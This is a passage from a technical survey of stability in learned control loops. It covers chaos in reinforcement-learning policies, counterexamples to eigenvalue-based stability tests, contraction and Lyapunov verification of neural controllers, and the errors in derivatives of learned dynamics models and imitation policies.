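A positive exponent can also make a policy hard to train. Reinforcement learning usually discounts the future, multiplying a cost t steps ahead by γ^t, with γ slightly below 1. The discounted total is the return. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) studies how the return changes with the starting state and the policy's weights.

Suppose two runs start a small distance δ apart, and the distance grows at rate λ. They become completely different after about ln(1/δ)/λ steps. By then, the discount has reduced all later costs by the factor

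δ^α, where α = −ln γ / λ.

If λ is below −ln γ, the discount shrinks costs faster than the runs separate, and the difference in return is at most proportional to δ. If λ is above −ln γ, α is below 1 and the difference may be as large as a multiple of δ^α, which shrinks more slowly than δ. The return may then have no gradient for a training algorithm to follow.

For γ = 0.99, the threshold is 0.01005. With Dreamer V3's exponent of 0.1614 on walker walk, α would be 0.062. Making the initial difference a million times smaller would reduce the bound on the change in return by a factor of only 2.4.

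This is a worst-case bound. Wang and colleagues point out that the return is flat if the cost is the same in every state, however chaotic the motion is. Young and Pugeault therefore overstate the result when they write that the return is a fractal whenever λ1 exceeds the threshold. Wang and colleagues give an example that reaches the bound, a loop that multiplies a number by θ > 1 and clips it between −1 and 1, but that loop is not chaotic and has a single rough point, at its unstable fixed point 0.

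Their experiments give some evidence of wider roughness. They evaluated randomly chosen policies at many nearby weight settings and measured how quickly the variation in return shrank as the settings moved closer together. For an inverted pendulum, the variation shrank as it would for a smooth function. For the acrobot, a two-link pendulum known for chaotic motion, they estimated α at 0.43 with γ = 0.9. They also plot the return for the logistic map s' = θs(1 − s) with θ between 3.3 and 3.9, and it gets rougher as γ rises. (They describe the map as chaotic from 3.3, but there it has a stable two-step cycle with exponent −0.62. Chaos begins near 3.57.)

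Strictly, the surface is rough only over an infinite horizon. Wang and colleagues note that the return over finitely many steps is smooth if the dynamics are differentiable. It may still be so steep and wavy that its slope at a point is useless beyond a tiny distance from that point.

The second stage of training in *GIFT* achieved more than its positive exponents suggest, because it brought SAC's exponents below the 0.01005 threshold on five of the six tasks. On walker running, it brought the exponent to 0.0106, slightly above the threshold.

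### Whether a positive exponent is a fault

Young and Pugeault regard chaos as a defect even in policies that earn high rewards, because nobody can predict their long-term behaviour from an approximate measurement. They also found that chaos can reduce reward. When they displaced the walker in one direction by varying amounts, a SAC policy that did well on average had some runs with much lower total rewards. *GIFT* shows a SAC humanoid that falls over and one with the extra training that stays upright from the same start.

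But chaotic motion can stay within a region where every state is good. The logistic map at θ = 4 never leaves the range from 0 to 1. If the reward is the state s itself, two nearby starts soon produce unrelated sequences of rewards, yet the long-run average is 0.5 for almost every start. Dreamer V3's cart-pole policy may be a practical example, with the cart and pole wandering within a region where the reward is high. Its λ1 was positive, but it scored 979 out of a possible 1,000. Young and Pugeault also computed an exponent for the rewards alone, which was negative on the simple tasks.

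In *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz (2026) develop this idea into a theorem. If γK < 1, nearby starting states have similar distributions of returns even when individual runs diverge. Here K limits how far apart the next-state distributions can be for two nearby states under the same action. The distance between two distributions is how far probability must be moved to turn one into the other.

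Rudd-Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the condition fails for deterministic, fully observed chaotic loops, but argue that noise usually restores it in practice. However, adding the same random noise to every next state does not restore it. Two next states a distance d apart become two identical clouds whose centres are d apart, so the distance between the clouds is still d. The theorem therefore covers fewer chaotic systems than they suggest.

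The exponent alone is not enough to judge whether a policy is faulty. A positive λ1 may be harmless if a walker's deviations change only the timing of its steps, but it is a serious problem if some deviations end in a fall or if another machine has to predict the walker's position two seconds ahead. Distinguishing these cases requires checking which state variables diverge and how low the returns fall across many slightly different starts. Young and Pugeault's walker would fail that check because of its occasional bad runs, which its high average reward alone would not have revealed.

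## From every state to a whole region: a counterexample and the conditions that repair it

A stable fixed point guarantees convergence only from some neighbourhood, and a Lyapunov exponent describes one trajectory at a time. To cover a whole region, one could compute the Jacobian at every state and require its spectral radius to be below 1. This guarantees that every trajectory converges to the fixed point if there is only one state variable, but not if there are two or more.

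### The Markus-Yamabe conjecture

In 1960, Markus and Yamabe conjectured the continuous-time version, that if all eigenvalues of the Jacobian have negative real parts at every state, then every trajectory converges to the equilibrium. Feßler, Glutsyuk and Gutiérrez each proved this for two state variables in the mid-1990s, according to Castañeda and Robledo. The conjecture is false for three or more. *Some Open Problems in Low Dimensional Dynamical Systems* (Gasull, 2020) gives a polynomial counterexample from 1997 in which every eigenvalue equals −1 at every state, yet one trajectory is (18e^t, −12e^(2t), e^(−t)), whose first two coordinates grow without bound.

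La Salle proposed the discrete version in 1976, which requires eigenvalues with absolute values below 1 instead of negative real parts. It can fail with as few as two state variables. *The Discrete and Continuous Markus–Yamabe Stability Conjectures* (Castañeda and Guíñez, 2011) lists the cases where it holds: one state variable, polynomial maps of the plane, and "triangular" maps of any size, in which each variable depends only on itself and the variables before it. Feedback loops are rarely triangular, because the state and the action depend on each other.

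Requiring a much smaller spectral radius does not help in three dimensions. One of Castañeda and Guíñez's counterexamples includes the loop

```
next x = 0.5 x - z (x + yz)²
next y = 0.5 y + (x + yz)²
next z = 0.5 z
```

All three eigenvalues are 0.5 at every state, but starting from (−4.59375, 1.96875, 1), x doubles and y quadruples at every step, as one can check by substitution. If 0.1 replaces 0.5, x grows tenfold and y a hundredfold per step along a similar trajectory.

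### A loop that passes the test and still cycles

Gasull and Mañosa (2018), in *Periodic orbits of discrete and continuous dynamical systems via Poincaré-Miranda theorem*, study a family of planar maps that we can read as a linear environment with a nonlinear policy. One member of the family is

```
next x1 = x2
next x2 = -0.9 x1 + u
u = 1.8 / (1 + x2²)²
```

If the policy always returned zero, the state would change sign and lose 10% of its length every two steps, so every trajectory would converge to the origin. The actual policy pushes with strength up to 1.8 when x2 is near zero and hardly pushes when x2 is large.

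The Jacobian is

```
J = |  0    1 |      s = -7.2 x2 / (1 + x2²)³
    | -0.9  s |
```

and its eigenvalues solve λ² − sλ + 0.9 = 0. They form a complex pair whenever s² is below 3.6, which means |s| below 1.897. The largest value of |s| occurs at x2² = 1/5 and is 1.863, so the eigenvalues are complex at every state. The product of the pair is 0.9, so each has absolute value √0.9 = 0.949. The snapshot spectral radius is therefore 0.949 everywhere in the plane.

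The loop has one fixed point, at x1 = x2 = 0.554, and it is asymptotically stable. But if the state starts at (−0.0970, 0.2412), the next three values of x2 are

```
 0.0873 + 1.6076 =  1.6949
-0.2170 + 0.1200 = -0.0970
-1.5254 + 1.7666 =  0.2412
```

and the state is back where it began. Rounded decimals alone would not prove that an exact cycle exists. Gasull and Mañosa prove it with the Poincaré-Miranda theorem, which extends the intermediate value theorem to several dimensions. They find a box in which the equations for a three-step cycle must have a solution, and the box contains no state with x1 = x2, so the solution cannot be the fixed point.

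Direct calculation shows that the Floquet multipliers of this cycle are a complex pair with absolute value 0.854, so the cycle attracts nearby trajectories. The trajectory from (0.5, 0.5) leads to the fixed point, and the trajectory from (0, 0) leads to the cycle. A few simulations would reveal the problem, but computing the spectral radius at every state in the plane would not.

### Why the eigenvalues miss the cycle

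The difference between two trajectories obeys an exact formula. For any states x and y,

F(y) − F(x) = J̄ (y − x),

where J̄ is the average of the Jacobian along the straight line from x to y. The difference after several steps is therefore a product of such averages applied to the initial difference.

If one trajectory stays at the fixed point and the other follows the cycle, J̄ has the same form as J at each of the cycle's three steps, with s equal to −1.77, −0.82 and −1.09. Each of these matrices also has spectral radius 0.949, but their product has eigenvalues 1 and 0.729. One eigenvalue is exactly 1 because the difference between the two trajectories returns to its starting value after three steps.

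The eigenvalue test fails in this loop because the Jacobians are multiplied along the trajectory; averaging them causes no problem here. Gasull and Mañosa note that the loop has exactly one other 3-cycle. By direct calculation, it passes through x2 = −0.215, 0.610 and 1.149, and its multipliers are 2.08 and 0.35. Some small deviations from that cycle therefore roughly double every three steps, although the spectral radius at each of its states is 0.949.

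Averaging can increase the spectral radius in other loops. The earlier matrices N1 and N2 both have spectral radius 0, but their average has spectral radius 1. Norms satisfy two bounds that spectral radii can violate: the norm of an average is at most the average of the norms, and the norm of a product is at most the product of the norms.

An older planar counterexample, by Szlenk, makes the gap between eigenvalues and growth even plainer. Alarcón, Castro and Labouriau (2012), in *A Local but Not Global Attractor for a Z_n-Symmetric Map*, analyse it in detail:

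```
next x = -k y³ / (1 + x² + y²)
next y =  k x³ / (1 + x² + y²)
```

with k between 1 and 1.155. The spectral radius is below 1 at every state and exactly 0 on the two axes. Take k = 1.1. A state on an axis moves to the other axis, and its distance r from the origin becomes 1.1r³/(1 + r²). At r = 3.16 the distance stays the same, which gives a cycle of four states. At each of these states the spectral radius is 0, yet a deviation along the axis grows by 18% per step. Any start farther out on an axis moves away from the origin forever.

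In 2020, Gasull listed as an open problem whether a stricter condition would be enough in the plane. The condition is that, at every state, the matrix of absolute values of the Jacobian's entries has a spectral radius below 1. The loop with the 3-cycle does not settle the question, because it would meet this condition only if |s| stayed below 0.1.

### Checking every constant gain

Control engineers have a related test for loops in which a linear environment feeds a single measured number y to the policy. They replace the policy with a constant gain, u = −ky, and find the range of k for which the linear loop is stable. In 1957, Kalman incorrectly conjectured that if every k from 0 to S gives a stable loop, then so does every nonlinear policy whose slope stays between 0 and S. *Phase limitations of Zames-Falb multipliers* (Wang, Carrasco and Heath, 2017) reports that known counterexamples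 have as few as four state variables in continuous time and two in discrete time.

Seiler and Carrasco (2020), in *Construction of Periodic Counterexamples to the Discrete-Time Kalman Conjecture*, discuss a two-variable environment that is stable under every constant gain from 0 up to 3.61. Earlier work had found a nonlinear policy with slope at most 2.1 that makes it cycle through four states. The following policy, made of two ReLU neurons, also does this, by direct calculation:

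```
next y = 1.8 y - 0.81 (previous y) + u
u = -2.1 max(0, y - 1) + 2.1 max(0, -y - 1)
```

The policy does not respond to y between −1 and 1 and opposes it with slope 2.1 outside that range. Wherever the Jacobian exists, its spectral radius is 0.9. The origin is asymptotically stable, but the loop also has an attracting cycle in which y takes the values 1.83, 8.16, −1.83 and −8.16. All four values lie outside [−1, 1], so the Jacobian is the same at every state of the cycle. The policy's constant offset, which changes sign whenever y does and does not appear in any derivative, sustains the oscillation. Kalman's conjecture requires a smooth policy, but rounding off the corners at ±1 leaves the cycle unchanged.

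The true limit for this environment is much lower than 3.61. Seiler and Carrasco construct a policy with maximum slope 1.3028373 that produces a cycle, and an existing method proves stability for every policy with slopes between 0 and 1.3028317. The test with constant gains therefore overestimates the largest safe slope by a factor of nearly three.

### One norm for the whole region

The formula with J̄ also suggests a condition that does work. Suppose that a closed region D has these properties:

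1. D is convex, so the straight line between any two of its states stays inside it.
2. D is invariant, so the loop maps every state of D to a state of D.
3. In one fixed norm, the Jacobian at every state of D shrinks every vector to at most q times its length, for a single q below 1.

The average J̄ then shrinks vectors by the same factor, so the map is a contraction: any two trajectories in D get closer by at least the factor q at every step. D therefore contains exactly one fixed point, and every trajectory in D converges to it. The argument needs convexity to keep the line between two states inside D, where the Jacobian is bounded, and invariance to keep the trajectories there so that the bound applies at every step.

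The trolley satisfies these conditions on a large region. Its Jacobian at position p and velocity v is

```
J = |  1        0.5     |
    | -0.1 s   1 - 0.6 s |
```

where s is the slope of tanh at 0.1p + 0.6v, which is at most 1. Define the length of a deviation (p, v) as

√((p + v)² + (p + 5v)²).

For s = 1, J multiplies p + v by 0.9 and p + 5v by 0.5, so it multiplies every length by at most 0.9. For s = 0.37, the largest factor is 0.897. For any s in between, J is a weighted average of these two matrices, so the factor is still at most 0.9. All states of length up to 8.4 have s above 0.37. These states form an ellipse, which is convex. The ellipse is invariant because the origin is a fixed point and each step brings the state closer to the origin.

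This proves that a trolley released at rest anywhere within 5.9 units of the origin returns to it. The earlier radius formula guaranteed this only within 1.4 units. The new radius is larger because this proof bounds the Jacobian directly over the whole region, whereas the earlier formula bounds how fast the Jacobian can change and assumes it always changes that fast.

Contraction also limits the effect of disturbances. If each step adds a disturbance of length at most w, and the state stays in D, the disturbed trajectory ends up within about w/(1 − q) of the undisturbed one. For the trolley, q = 0.9, so this distance is at most about 10w.

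The norm may also vary from state to state. A contraction metric measures a small deviation d at state x by √(dᵀM(x)d), where M(x) is a symmetric positive definite matrix that changes smoothly with x. The condition becomes

J(x)ᵀ M(F(x)) J(x) ≤ q² M(x),

in the sense that the right side minus the left side has no negative eigenvalues. M must also stay between two fixed positive bounds. Tsukamoto and colleagues point out that, unlike most Lyapunov methods, this approach needs no extra conditions when the dynamics change with time. Its conclusion is also stronger than convergence to a fixed point, since it says that all trajectories approach one another. A search for a contraction metric is therefore a search for more than many applications need.

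Another way to obtain a norm bound is to limit the policy during training. *Stability-Certified Reinforcement Learning via Spectral Normalization* (Takase, Yoshikawa and colleagues, 2020) takes this approach with a linear environment. The environment's gain is the largest possible ratio of total output to total input, each measured as the square root of its summed squares. The product of the norms of a network's weight matrices bounds the network's gain, provided the activation functions never amplify their inputs. If the environment's gain times this product is below 1, the small-gain theorem guarantees stability for the whole state space.

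Takase and colleagues acknowledge that the policy may perform poorly because this condition is so strict. The condition also excludes every environment without a finite gain, such as a linearised inverted pendulum or the trolley, which rolls away forever after a single push if nothing stops it. Their second method therefore limits the weights less severely and checks for local stability after training.

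### From the joint spectral radius to a norm

Finding the right norm takes some skill, but the joint spectral radius determines whether one exists. Suppose that the Jacobians at all states of D form a bounded set with a joint spectral radius below 1. Choose a number q between that radius and 1. Then, for some constant C, every product of k of these matrices has norm at most C qᵏ. Define a new length for each vector v:

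|v|* = the least upper bound of |Pv| / qᵏ, over every k ≥ 0 and every product P of k Jacobians from the set.

For k = 0, the only product is the identity, so |v|* is at least |v|. It is also at most C|v|, so it is finite. Doubling v doubles |v|*, and |v|* satisfies the triangle inequality because each |Pv| does, so |v|* is a norm.

Now apply any Jacobian J from the set. If P is a product of k matrices, then PJ is a product of k + 1, so

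|PJv| / qᵏ = q · |PJv| / qᵏ⁺¹ ≤ q |v|*.

The least upper bound over all P gives |Jv|* ≤ q|v|*, so every Jacobian in the set shrinks every vector in the same norm. If D is closed, convex and invariant, the loop contracts on D.

Conversely, if one norm gives a factor of at most q for every Jacobian, a product of k of them has norm at most qᵏ, so the joint spectral radius is at most q. For the trolley's ellipse, the joint spectral radius is therefore exactly 0.9, since the matrix at the origin has that spectral radius. For the loop with the 3-cycle, the multiplier over three steps is 2.08, so the joint spectral radius over the plane is at least 2.08^(1/3) ≈ 1.28, and no single norm can give a factor below 1 for every Jacobian there.

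### Lyapunov functions and how a program checks them

A Lyapunov function V must fall at every step and be positive everywhere except at the fixed point, where it is zero. Trajectories don't have to approach each other, and the region doesn't have to be convex. For the loop x' = x³, V = x² becomes x⁶ after one step. On the range from −0.9 to 0.9, x⁶ is at most 0.66 times x², so every trajectory that starts in that range converges to zero.

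For a neural policy, V is often a second neural network, and the difficulty is to prove the inequality at every state of a region. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how to put the problem into a form that a program can check. Choose a box B around the fixed point, a level c and a rate κ between 0 and 1. At every state x in B, the program must confirm one of the following:

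- V(x) is at least c.
- V(F(x)) is at most (1 − κ)V(x), and F(x) is still in B.

If it succeeds, every trajectory that starts in B with V below c converges to the fixed point. V keeps falling along the trajectory, so it stays below c, and the second condition keeps the state inside B. The inequality need not hold where V is at least c, which is useful because it often fails in the corners of a box.

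The verifier, alpha-beta-CROWN, encloses each nonlinear operation, such as tanh, between two straight lines that are valid over the box. It carries these bounds through the policy, the environment and V to obtain a guaranteed bound on the whole expression. If that bound is too loose to show whether the condition holds, the verifier splits the box and tries again on the smaller pieces, where the lines fit more closely. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once. The verifier also searches for states that violate the condition. It may run out of time without an answer.

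This method is difficult to apply close to the fixed point, because both sides of the inequality approach zero and even tiny errors in the bounds matter. For continuous time, Li, Zhong and colleagues leave out a small set around the fixed point and prove that trajectories enter it. If that set is small enough, the linearisation can complete the proof, as it did for Quartz and colleagues' pendulum.

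The same program can check contraction by comparing the distance between x and x + d before and after a step, for every x in the region and every small d. This avoids derivatives, so it also works for ReLU policies, but it doubles the number of variables to search over.

### What recent verifications have achieved

The same group trained controllers together with Lyapunov functions for continuous-time systems in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025). The table gives some of their results. The volumes are not comparable between systems, because each volume's unit is the product of the units of that system's state variables.

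| System | State variables | Volume of region | What supports it | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path tracking | 2 | 122 | Proof of convergence to a small set | 3.8 seconds |
| Pendulum, large torque | 2 | 2,947 | Proof of convergence to a small set | 3.6 seconds |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 306 | Proof of convergence to a small set | 21 hours |
| Quadrotor in a plane | 6 | 6.6 million | Search for violations; proof only that trajectories stay in a set | 58 hours |
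| Quadrotor in space | 12 | 1.2 billion | Simulated trajectories only | none |

These are large improvements over earlier work. The best earlier method for cart-pole gave a region of volume 0.93. dReal, an SMT solver that many earlier studies used, returned no result for the new cart-pole controller. On the two-variable systems, dReal took between 114 seconds and 11 hours, while alpha-beta-CROWN took at most four seconds.

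Going from two state variables to four increased the verification time about 20,000-fold. For the six-variable quadrotor, the program checked only a thin shell, where V lies between 0.2 and 0.20001. This check proves that a trajectory starting inside the shell cannot get out, but not that it converges to the target.

Two later papers also work in low dimensions. In *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), dReal certified a controller for a magnetically levitated iron ball with three state variables. A numerical check suggested that the true region of attraction was larger than the certified one. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) treats discrete-time loops. It builds V from networks that are positive by design, which leaves fewer conditions to check, and then enlarges the certified region without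 retraining. It leaves higher-dimensional systems to future work.

### Why testing many states is not enough

Measuring the Jacobian at many states takes much less work than a proof, but it proves nothing about the states in between, even if one measures a norm instead of the spectral radius.

With the plant x' = x + u and the policy u = −0.5x, the loop halves x at every step. At each of the test points 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, the loop's derivative is 0.5. Four extra ReLU neurons can change the policy's output only between 0.51 and 0.59, raising it by 0.275 from 0.54 to 0.56. The loop then maps x = 0.55 to 0.275 + 0.275 = 0.55. This is a second stable fixed point, so a state that starts there stays there instead of going to 0. Every test still gives the same action and derivative as before.

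Ruling out such changes requires a bound on how fast the Jacobian can vary. Suppose that the Jacobian changes between any two states by at most L times the distance between them, that its norm is at most q at every tested state, and that every state in the region lies within a distance r of a tested one. Its norm is then at most q + Lr throughout the region. If q + Lr is below 1 and the region is closed, convex and invariant, the loop contracts there.

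In the example, q is 0.5 and r is 0.05, so any L below 10 is enough. A smooth version of the added bump that has the same height and fits between the tests at 0.5 and 0.6 would need an L of at least 440. A ReLU policy has no finite L wherever its Jacobian jumps, so one has to bound the matrices in all the linear regions instead. Verifiers in effect compute such bounds box by box, and can use larger boxes where the function is well behaved.

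Simulating trajectories tests convergence more directly, but it also cannot guarantee convergence from every start. If a million randomly chosen starts all converge, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a million starts drawn in the same way would fail. There could still be a small region from which trajectories fail to converge, or a large one that the sampling rarely reaches.

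Li, Zhong and colleagues found that their controllers could converge in every sampled trajectory and still fail formal verification. After only the first stage of training, this was true of all the cart-pole controllers. After the second stage, which trains on states that violate the Lyapunov condition, all of them passed. For the 12-variable quadrotor, more than a million simulated trajectories converged, although a longer search could often still find violations. A violation means that V fails to decrease at some state, so a different V might still work for the same controller. Without a valid V, the only evidence of convergence is the sampled trajectories.

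Covering a region with a grid quickly becomes impossible as the number of variables grows. With ten points per variable, a grid has 100 points for a pendulum, 10,000 for a cart-pole, and 10^108 for the simulated humanoid in the SALSA-RL experiments, which has 108 observations. Even that last grid would be coarse, because in 108 dimensions the centre of a grid cell is more than five grid spacings from the nearest tested point.

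## When the dynamics are learned: accurate predictions with wrong derivatives

Most of the verifications in the previous section start from equations for the environment. Without such equations, researchers often train a network to predict the next state and differentiate the network instead. The resulting matrix describes the learned model, but it describes the real loop only if the model's derivatives are also right, which accurate predictions do not guarantee.

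Suppose the real loop is x' = 0.5x and the model has learned

x' = 0.5x + 0.01 sin(200x).

The model's predictions are never off by more than 0.01, but its slope is 0.5 + 2cos(200x), which ranges from −1.5 to 2.5. At the fixed point x = 0 the slope is 2.5, so linearising the model gives an unstable loop where the real one is stable. Longer simulations would not reveal the mistake, because the real loop halves any existing discrepancy at each step. A simulated and a real trajectory from the same start therefore never differ by more than 0.02.

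The same kind of ripple can hide an instability. If the real loop is x' = 1.2x and the model is x' = 1.2x − 0.005 sin(200x), predictions are within 0.005, but the model's slope at zero is 0.2, which would indicate stability. *Characterizing control between interacting subsystems with deep Jacobian estimation* (Eisen, Ostrow and colleagues, 2025) gives the limiting case of cos(nx)/n, which approaches zero as n grows while its slope still oscillates between −1 and 1.

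A limit on curvature rules out such ripples. Suppose the prediction error is at most ε everywhere and its second derivative is at most M. Comparing the error at x + h with the error at x − h shows that the slope is wrong by at most ε/h + Mh/2, for any h. The best h is √(2ε/M), which gives

slope error ≤ √(2εM).

For the first ripple, ε is 0.01 and M is 400, so the bound is 2.8 and the true value is 2. With M fixed, making predictions a hundred times more accurate tightens the bound on the slope only tenfold. M is usually unknown for a trained network.

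### The Lorenz system

In *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024) measured how much this matters for the Lorenz system, three equations from 1963 that describe a simplified atmosphere. The system is chaotic, with Lyapunov exponents of about 0.9, 0 and −14.5 per unit of time. The researchers trained neural ODEs, networks that return a rate of change for a numerical solver to integrate, on 10,000 points spaced 0.01 time units apart. The fully connected network had an average relative error below 5% on 8,000 test points.

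They then trained the same kinds of network with Jacobian matching, which adds the squared difference between the network's Jacobian and the true one to the loss. The table gives the distance between the true and learned lists of three exponents.

| Network | Trained on predictions | Trained on derivatives too |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 9.70 | 0.012 |
| ResNet | 10.85 | 0.011 |
| Fourier neural operator | 22.16 | 0.051 |

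The ordinary fully connected network still got the leading exponent roughly right but missed the contracting one, probably because a recorded trajectory contains almost no deviations in that direction for the network to learn from. At a rate of −14.5, a deviation shrinks about two-million-fold in one unit of time.

This model therefore gives the right answer about whether the system is chaotic, but not about how fast it recovers from a push. For a policy that is supposed to be stable, the recovery rate is what matters. If the loop settles to a fixed point, all its exponents are negative, including the leading one, and recorded trajectories bunch together in every direction. The model's success with Lorenz's leading exponent is thus poor evidence that a learned model can certify a stable policy.

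Matching the long-run statistics does not guarantee accurate exponents either. The ordinary ResNet's trajectories covered the state space much as the real system's do, with a distance of 1.36 between the two distributions, compared with 18.97 for the fully connected network. But its exponents were slightly worse than the fully connected network's.

Jacobian matching also helped in a larger system, the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation with 127 variables. The best network trained this way estimated more than half of the first 64 Lyapunov exponents to within 10%, while the best ordinarily trained network did so for two. But Jacobian matching failed on the "plucked tent map", where the exponents stayed wrong even though the values and derivatives were accurate. Park and colleagues explain this with a shadowing theorem. Under strong assumptions, including uniform rates of expansion and contraction,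 a model with accurate values and derivatives produces trajectories that stay near real ones. But those real trajectories may be highly unusual, and then averages along the model's trajectories are wrong.

Jacobian matching is also limited in practice because it needs the true Jacobian during training. Anyone who has that Jacobian at the relevant states can linearise the real system directly.

### Derivatives from trajectories alone

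Eisen and colleagues avoid this requirement with a network that outputs the Jacobian itself. Integrating the Jacobian along a line between two states gives the difference between their rates of change, which the method uses to predict the trajectory. Training compares this prediction with the data. A trajectory constrains the Jacobian only in the directions the system moves, so Eisen and colleagues add a penalty for nonzero integrals around closed loops, since a true Jacobian always integrates to zero around them. On Lorenz data with 10% noise, removing this penalty raised the average Jacobian error from 6.5 to 58.2.

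They compared their method with an ordinary neural ODE. On the Lorenz system with 1%, 5% and 10% noise, their method's Jacobian errors were 3.3, 5.1 and 6.4, and the neural ODE's were 8.7, 26.0 and 26.7. At 1% noise the neural ODE predicted better over ten steps, with a mean squared error of 0.045 against 0.07, so choosing by prediction error would have selected the model with the worse derivatives.

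Eisen and colleagues also tested both methods on a recurrent network with 128 neurons that had learned a memory task. The neural ODE explained about 99.7% of the variation in the network's states but none of the variation in its Jacobian. Their method explained between 59% and 68% of the variation in the Jacobian. A much wider neural ODE did almost as well at 10% noise, though not at 5%, so some of the gap depends on the architecture and the data.

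*Watch your neighbors* (Ko, Giraldo and Lee, May 2026) proposes another training method that doesn't need known derivatives. For each recorded state, the method finds nearby recorded states and tracks where the group goes next. Training then penalises the model if it moves and deforms the group differently from how it moves and deforms in the data. This captures expansion and contraction directly, because a group that gets thinner in the data must also get thinner in the model to avoid the penalty.

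Measurement noise swamps the distance between very close neighbours, so Ko and colleagues ignore any neighbour closer than eight times the standard deviation of the noise. At 10% noise, this cutoff is 0.8 times the standard deviation of the data. The remaining neighbours are not very close, so the calculation includes second derivatives to compensate.

Ko and colleagues tested three chaotic systems with three, four and six variables, at 1%, 5% and 10% noise. On the Lorenz system at 10% noise, ordinary training produced a moderately accurate rate of change over most of the attractor, but Jacobians that they call "completely erroneous". Their method gave more accurate Jacobians than ordinary training in every setting. It also gave more accurate Jacobians than DySLIM, which trains the model to match the long-run distribution of states, although DySLIM matched that distribution slightly better.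 The negative exponents were again the hardest to recover.

Ko and colleagues chose the method's settings using noise-free validation data, which a real application would not have. The method also needs many recorded states that are close to one another, and these become scarce as the number of variables grows.

### Second derivatives and rare failures

Matching Jacobians at the recorded states still leaves the states in between. Kang, Nguyen and Bui-Thanh (2026), in *Second-order consistency for learning chaotic dynamics via randomized Jacobian matching*, posted in June, add information about how the Jacobian changes. One version matches the second derivatives explicitly. The other matches Jacobians at randomly displaced states. If the displacements have standard deviation η in each coordinate, the average loss is

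Jacobian error² + η² × (second-derivative error)² + smaller terms,

provided the Jacobian error and η are both small. This second version penalises wrong curvature without ever computing it. Both need a reference simulator that one can start from any state and differentiate. They are meant for replacing a slow simulator with a fast network, and do not apply to a robot that has no simulator.

Kang and colleagues trained each version on noise-free Lorenz data with five random seeds and ran every trained model from 1,000 states on the attractor. They counted a run as a catastrophic outlier if it left the attractor or its leading exponent was off by more than 0.1.

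| Training added to one-step prediction | Outliers per 1,000 runs, by seed |
|---|---|
| Predictions from displaced states | 0, 0, 18, 38, 13 |
| Jacobians | 1, 27, 7, 3, 11 |
| Jacobians and second derivatives | 0, 4, 4, 3, 6 |
| Predictions and Jacobians from displaced states | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Training on second derivatives generally improved accuracy on the attractor, but four of the five seeds still had outliers. Kang and colleagues conclude that this training "does not by itself prevent catastrophic failures".

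Kang and colleagues traced one failure in a model trained on predictions from displaced states. The trajectory behaved normally for 139 time units, then passed close to the origin, where the real system would have turned it aside. In the model, it continued downwards, left the region covered by the training data and was captured by a small attractor that does not exist in the real system. The derivatives along the recorded trajectories cannot rule out a spurious attractor nearby. To test how close these attractors were, they pushed 2,000 states near this region downwards and measured the push needed for 1% of them to be captured. It was 0.58 with Jacobian matching, 1.35 with second derivatives added and 2.10 with displaced states.

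The five zeros are encouraging, but they come from only five trained networks. Even if 45% of training runs produced a model with outliers, a set of five runs would have none about one time in twenty.

A learned model's exponents can be wrong because its derivatives are wrong or because it visits the wrong states, and a second experiment separates these causes. Kang and colleagues replaced one component of a simulated 396-variable atmosphere with a learned model, which they trained at one level of external forcing and tested at twice that level. The model trained with Jacobian matching had fairly accurate leading exponents, yet it drifted into a regime of unrealistically large waves. The one trained on predictions alone greatly overestimated the exponents but stayed bounded. When they evaluated each model's Jacobian along the real trajectory instead of the model's own, the error in the exponents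 fell by 89% to 99.7%, so most of the error came from the models visiting the wrong states.

### Learned policies

A policy trained to imitate an expert raises a similar problem. We can compute its Jacobian K directly, because the trained network is the policy that will run. But K can be far from the expert's Jacobian even when the policy's actions are close to the expert's, so the learned loop A + BK can be unstable even though the expert's is stable. This may be why some of Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues' networks matched the optimal controller on test data but failed to stabilise the system.

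Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that this can happen even in systems that are stable without any control. Their construction starts from two linear environments, x' = A₁x + u and x' = A₂x + u. With one choice of their parameter, the matrices are

```
A1 = |  1.4  0.6 |     A2 = | -0.9  0.6 |
     | -0.6  0.2 |          |  0    0.2 |
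```

Their spectral radii are 0.8 and 0.9. Each environment has its own expert:

```
K1 = | -1.4  -0.6 |     K2 = | 0.9  -0.6 |
     |  0.6   0   |          | 0     0   |
```

Both experts produce the same closed loop, which sends (x1, x2) to (0, 0.2x2). If every demonstration starts with x1 = 0, then x1 stays at zero, and the recorded states and actions are identical in the two environments. The learner can tell from them that the first action should be −0.6x2, but not how to respond to x1.

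Any linear response the learner uses fails in one of the environments. If the first action includes a times x1, the loop has an eigenvalue of 1.4 + a in the first environment and a − 0.9 in the second. The best compromise is a = −0.25, but the eigenvalues are then 1.15 and −1.15, so a deviation of 0.001 in x1 grows past 1 within 50 steps. A policy that always returned zero would be stable in both environments, but it would not imitate the expert.

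In this linear example nothing would push x1 away from zero. The full theorem adds a nonlinear region where the expert is hard to learn exactly, so that the learner's small errors there provide the push. It applies under these conditions:

- The learner sees n expert trajectories of H steps, does not know the dynamics, and cannot experiment or ask for more.
- The environment and the expert are smooth and deterministic. The effect of any disturbance to the state or action dies out exponentially, both without control and with the expert in charge.
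- The learned policy uses only the current state. Its average action is smooth, with slope at most L and second derivative at most M, and any randomness it adds does not depend on the state.

There are then families of problems in which some learner achieves an error of order ε on the expert's own states, but every learner of this kind has, on at least one problem in the family, an expected extra cost of at least

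C · min{1.05^H ε, 1/(ML²)}

for a constant C. Here ε falls as a power of n. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. More demonstrations reduce ε, but the number needed to offset the growth increases exponentially with H.

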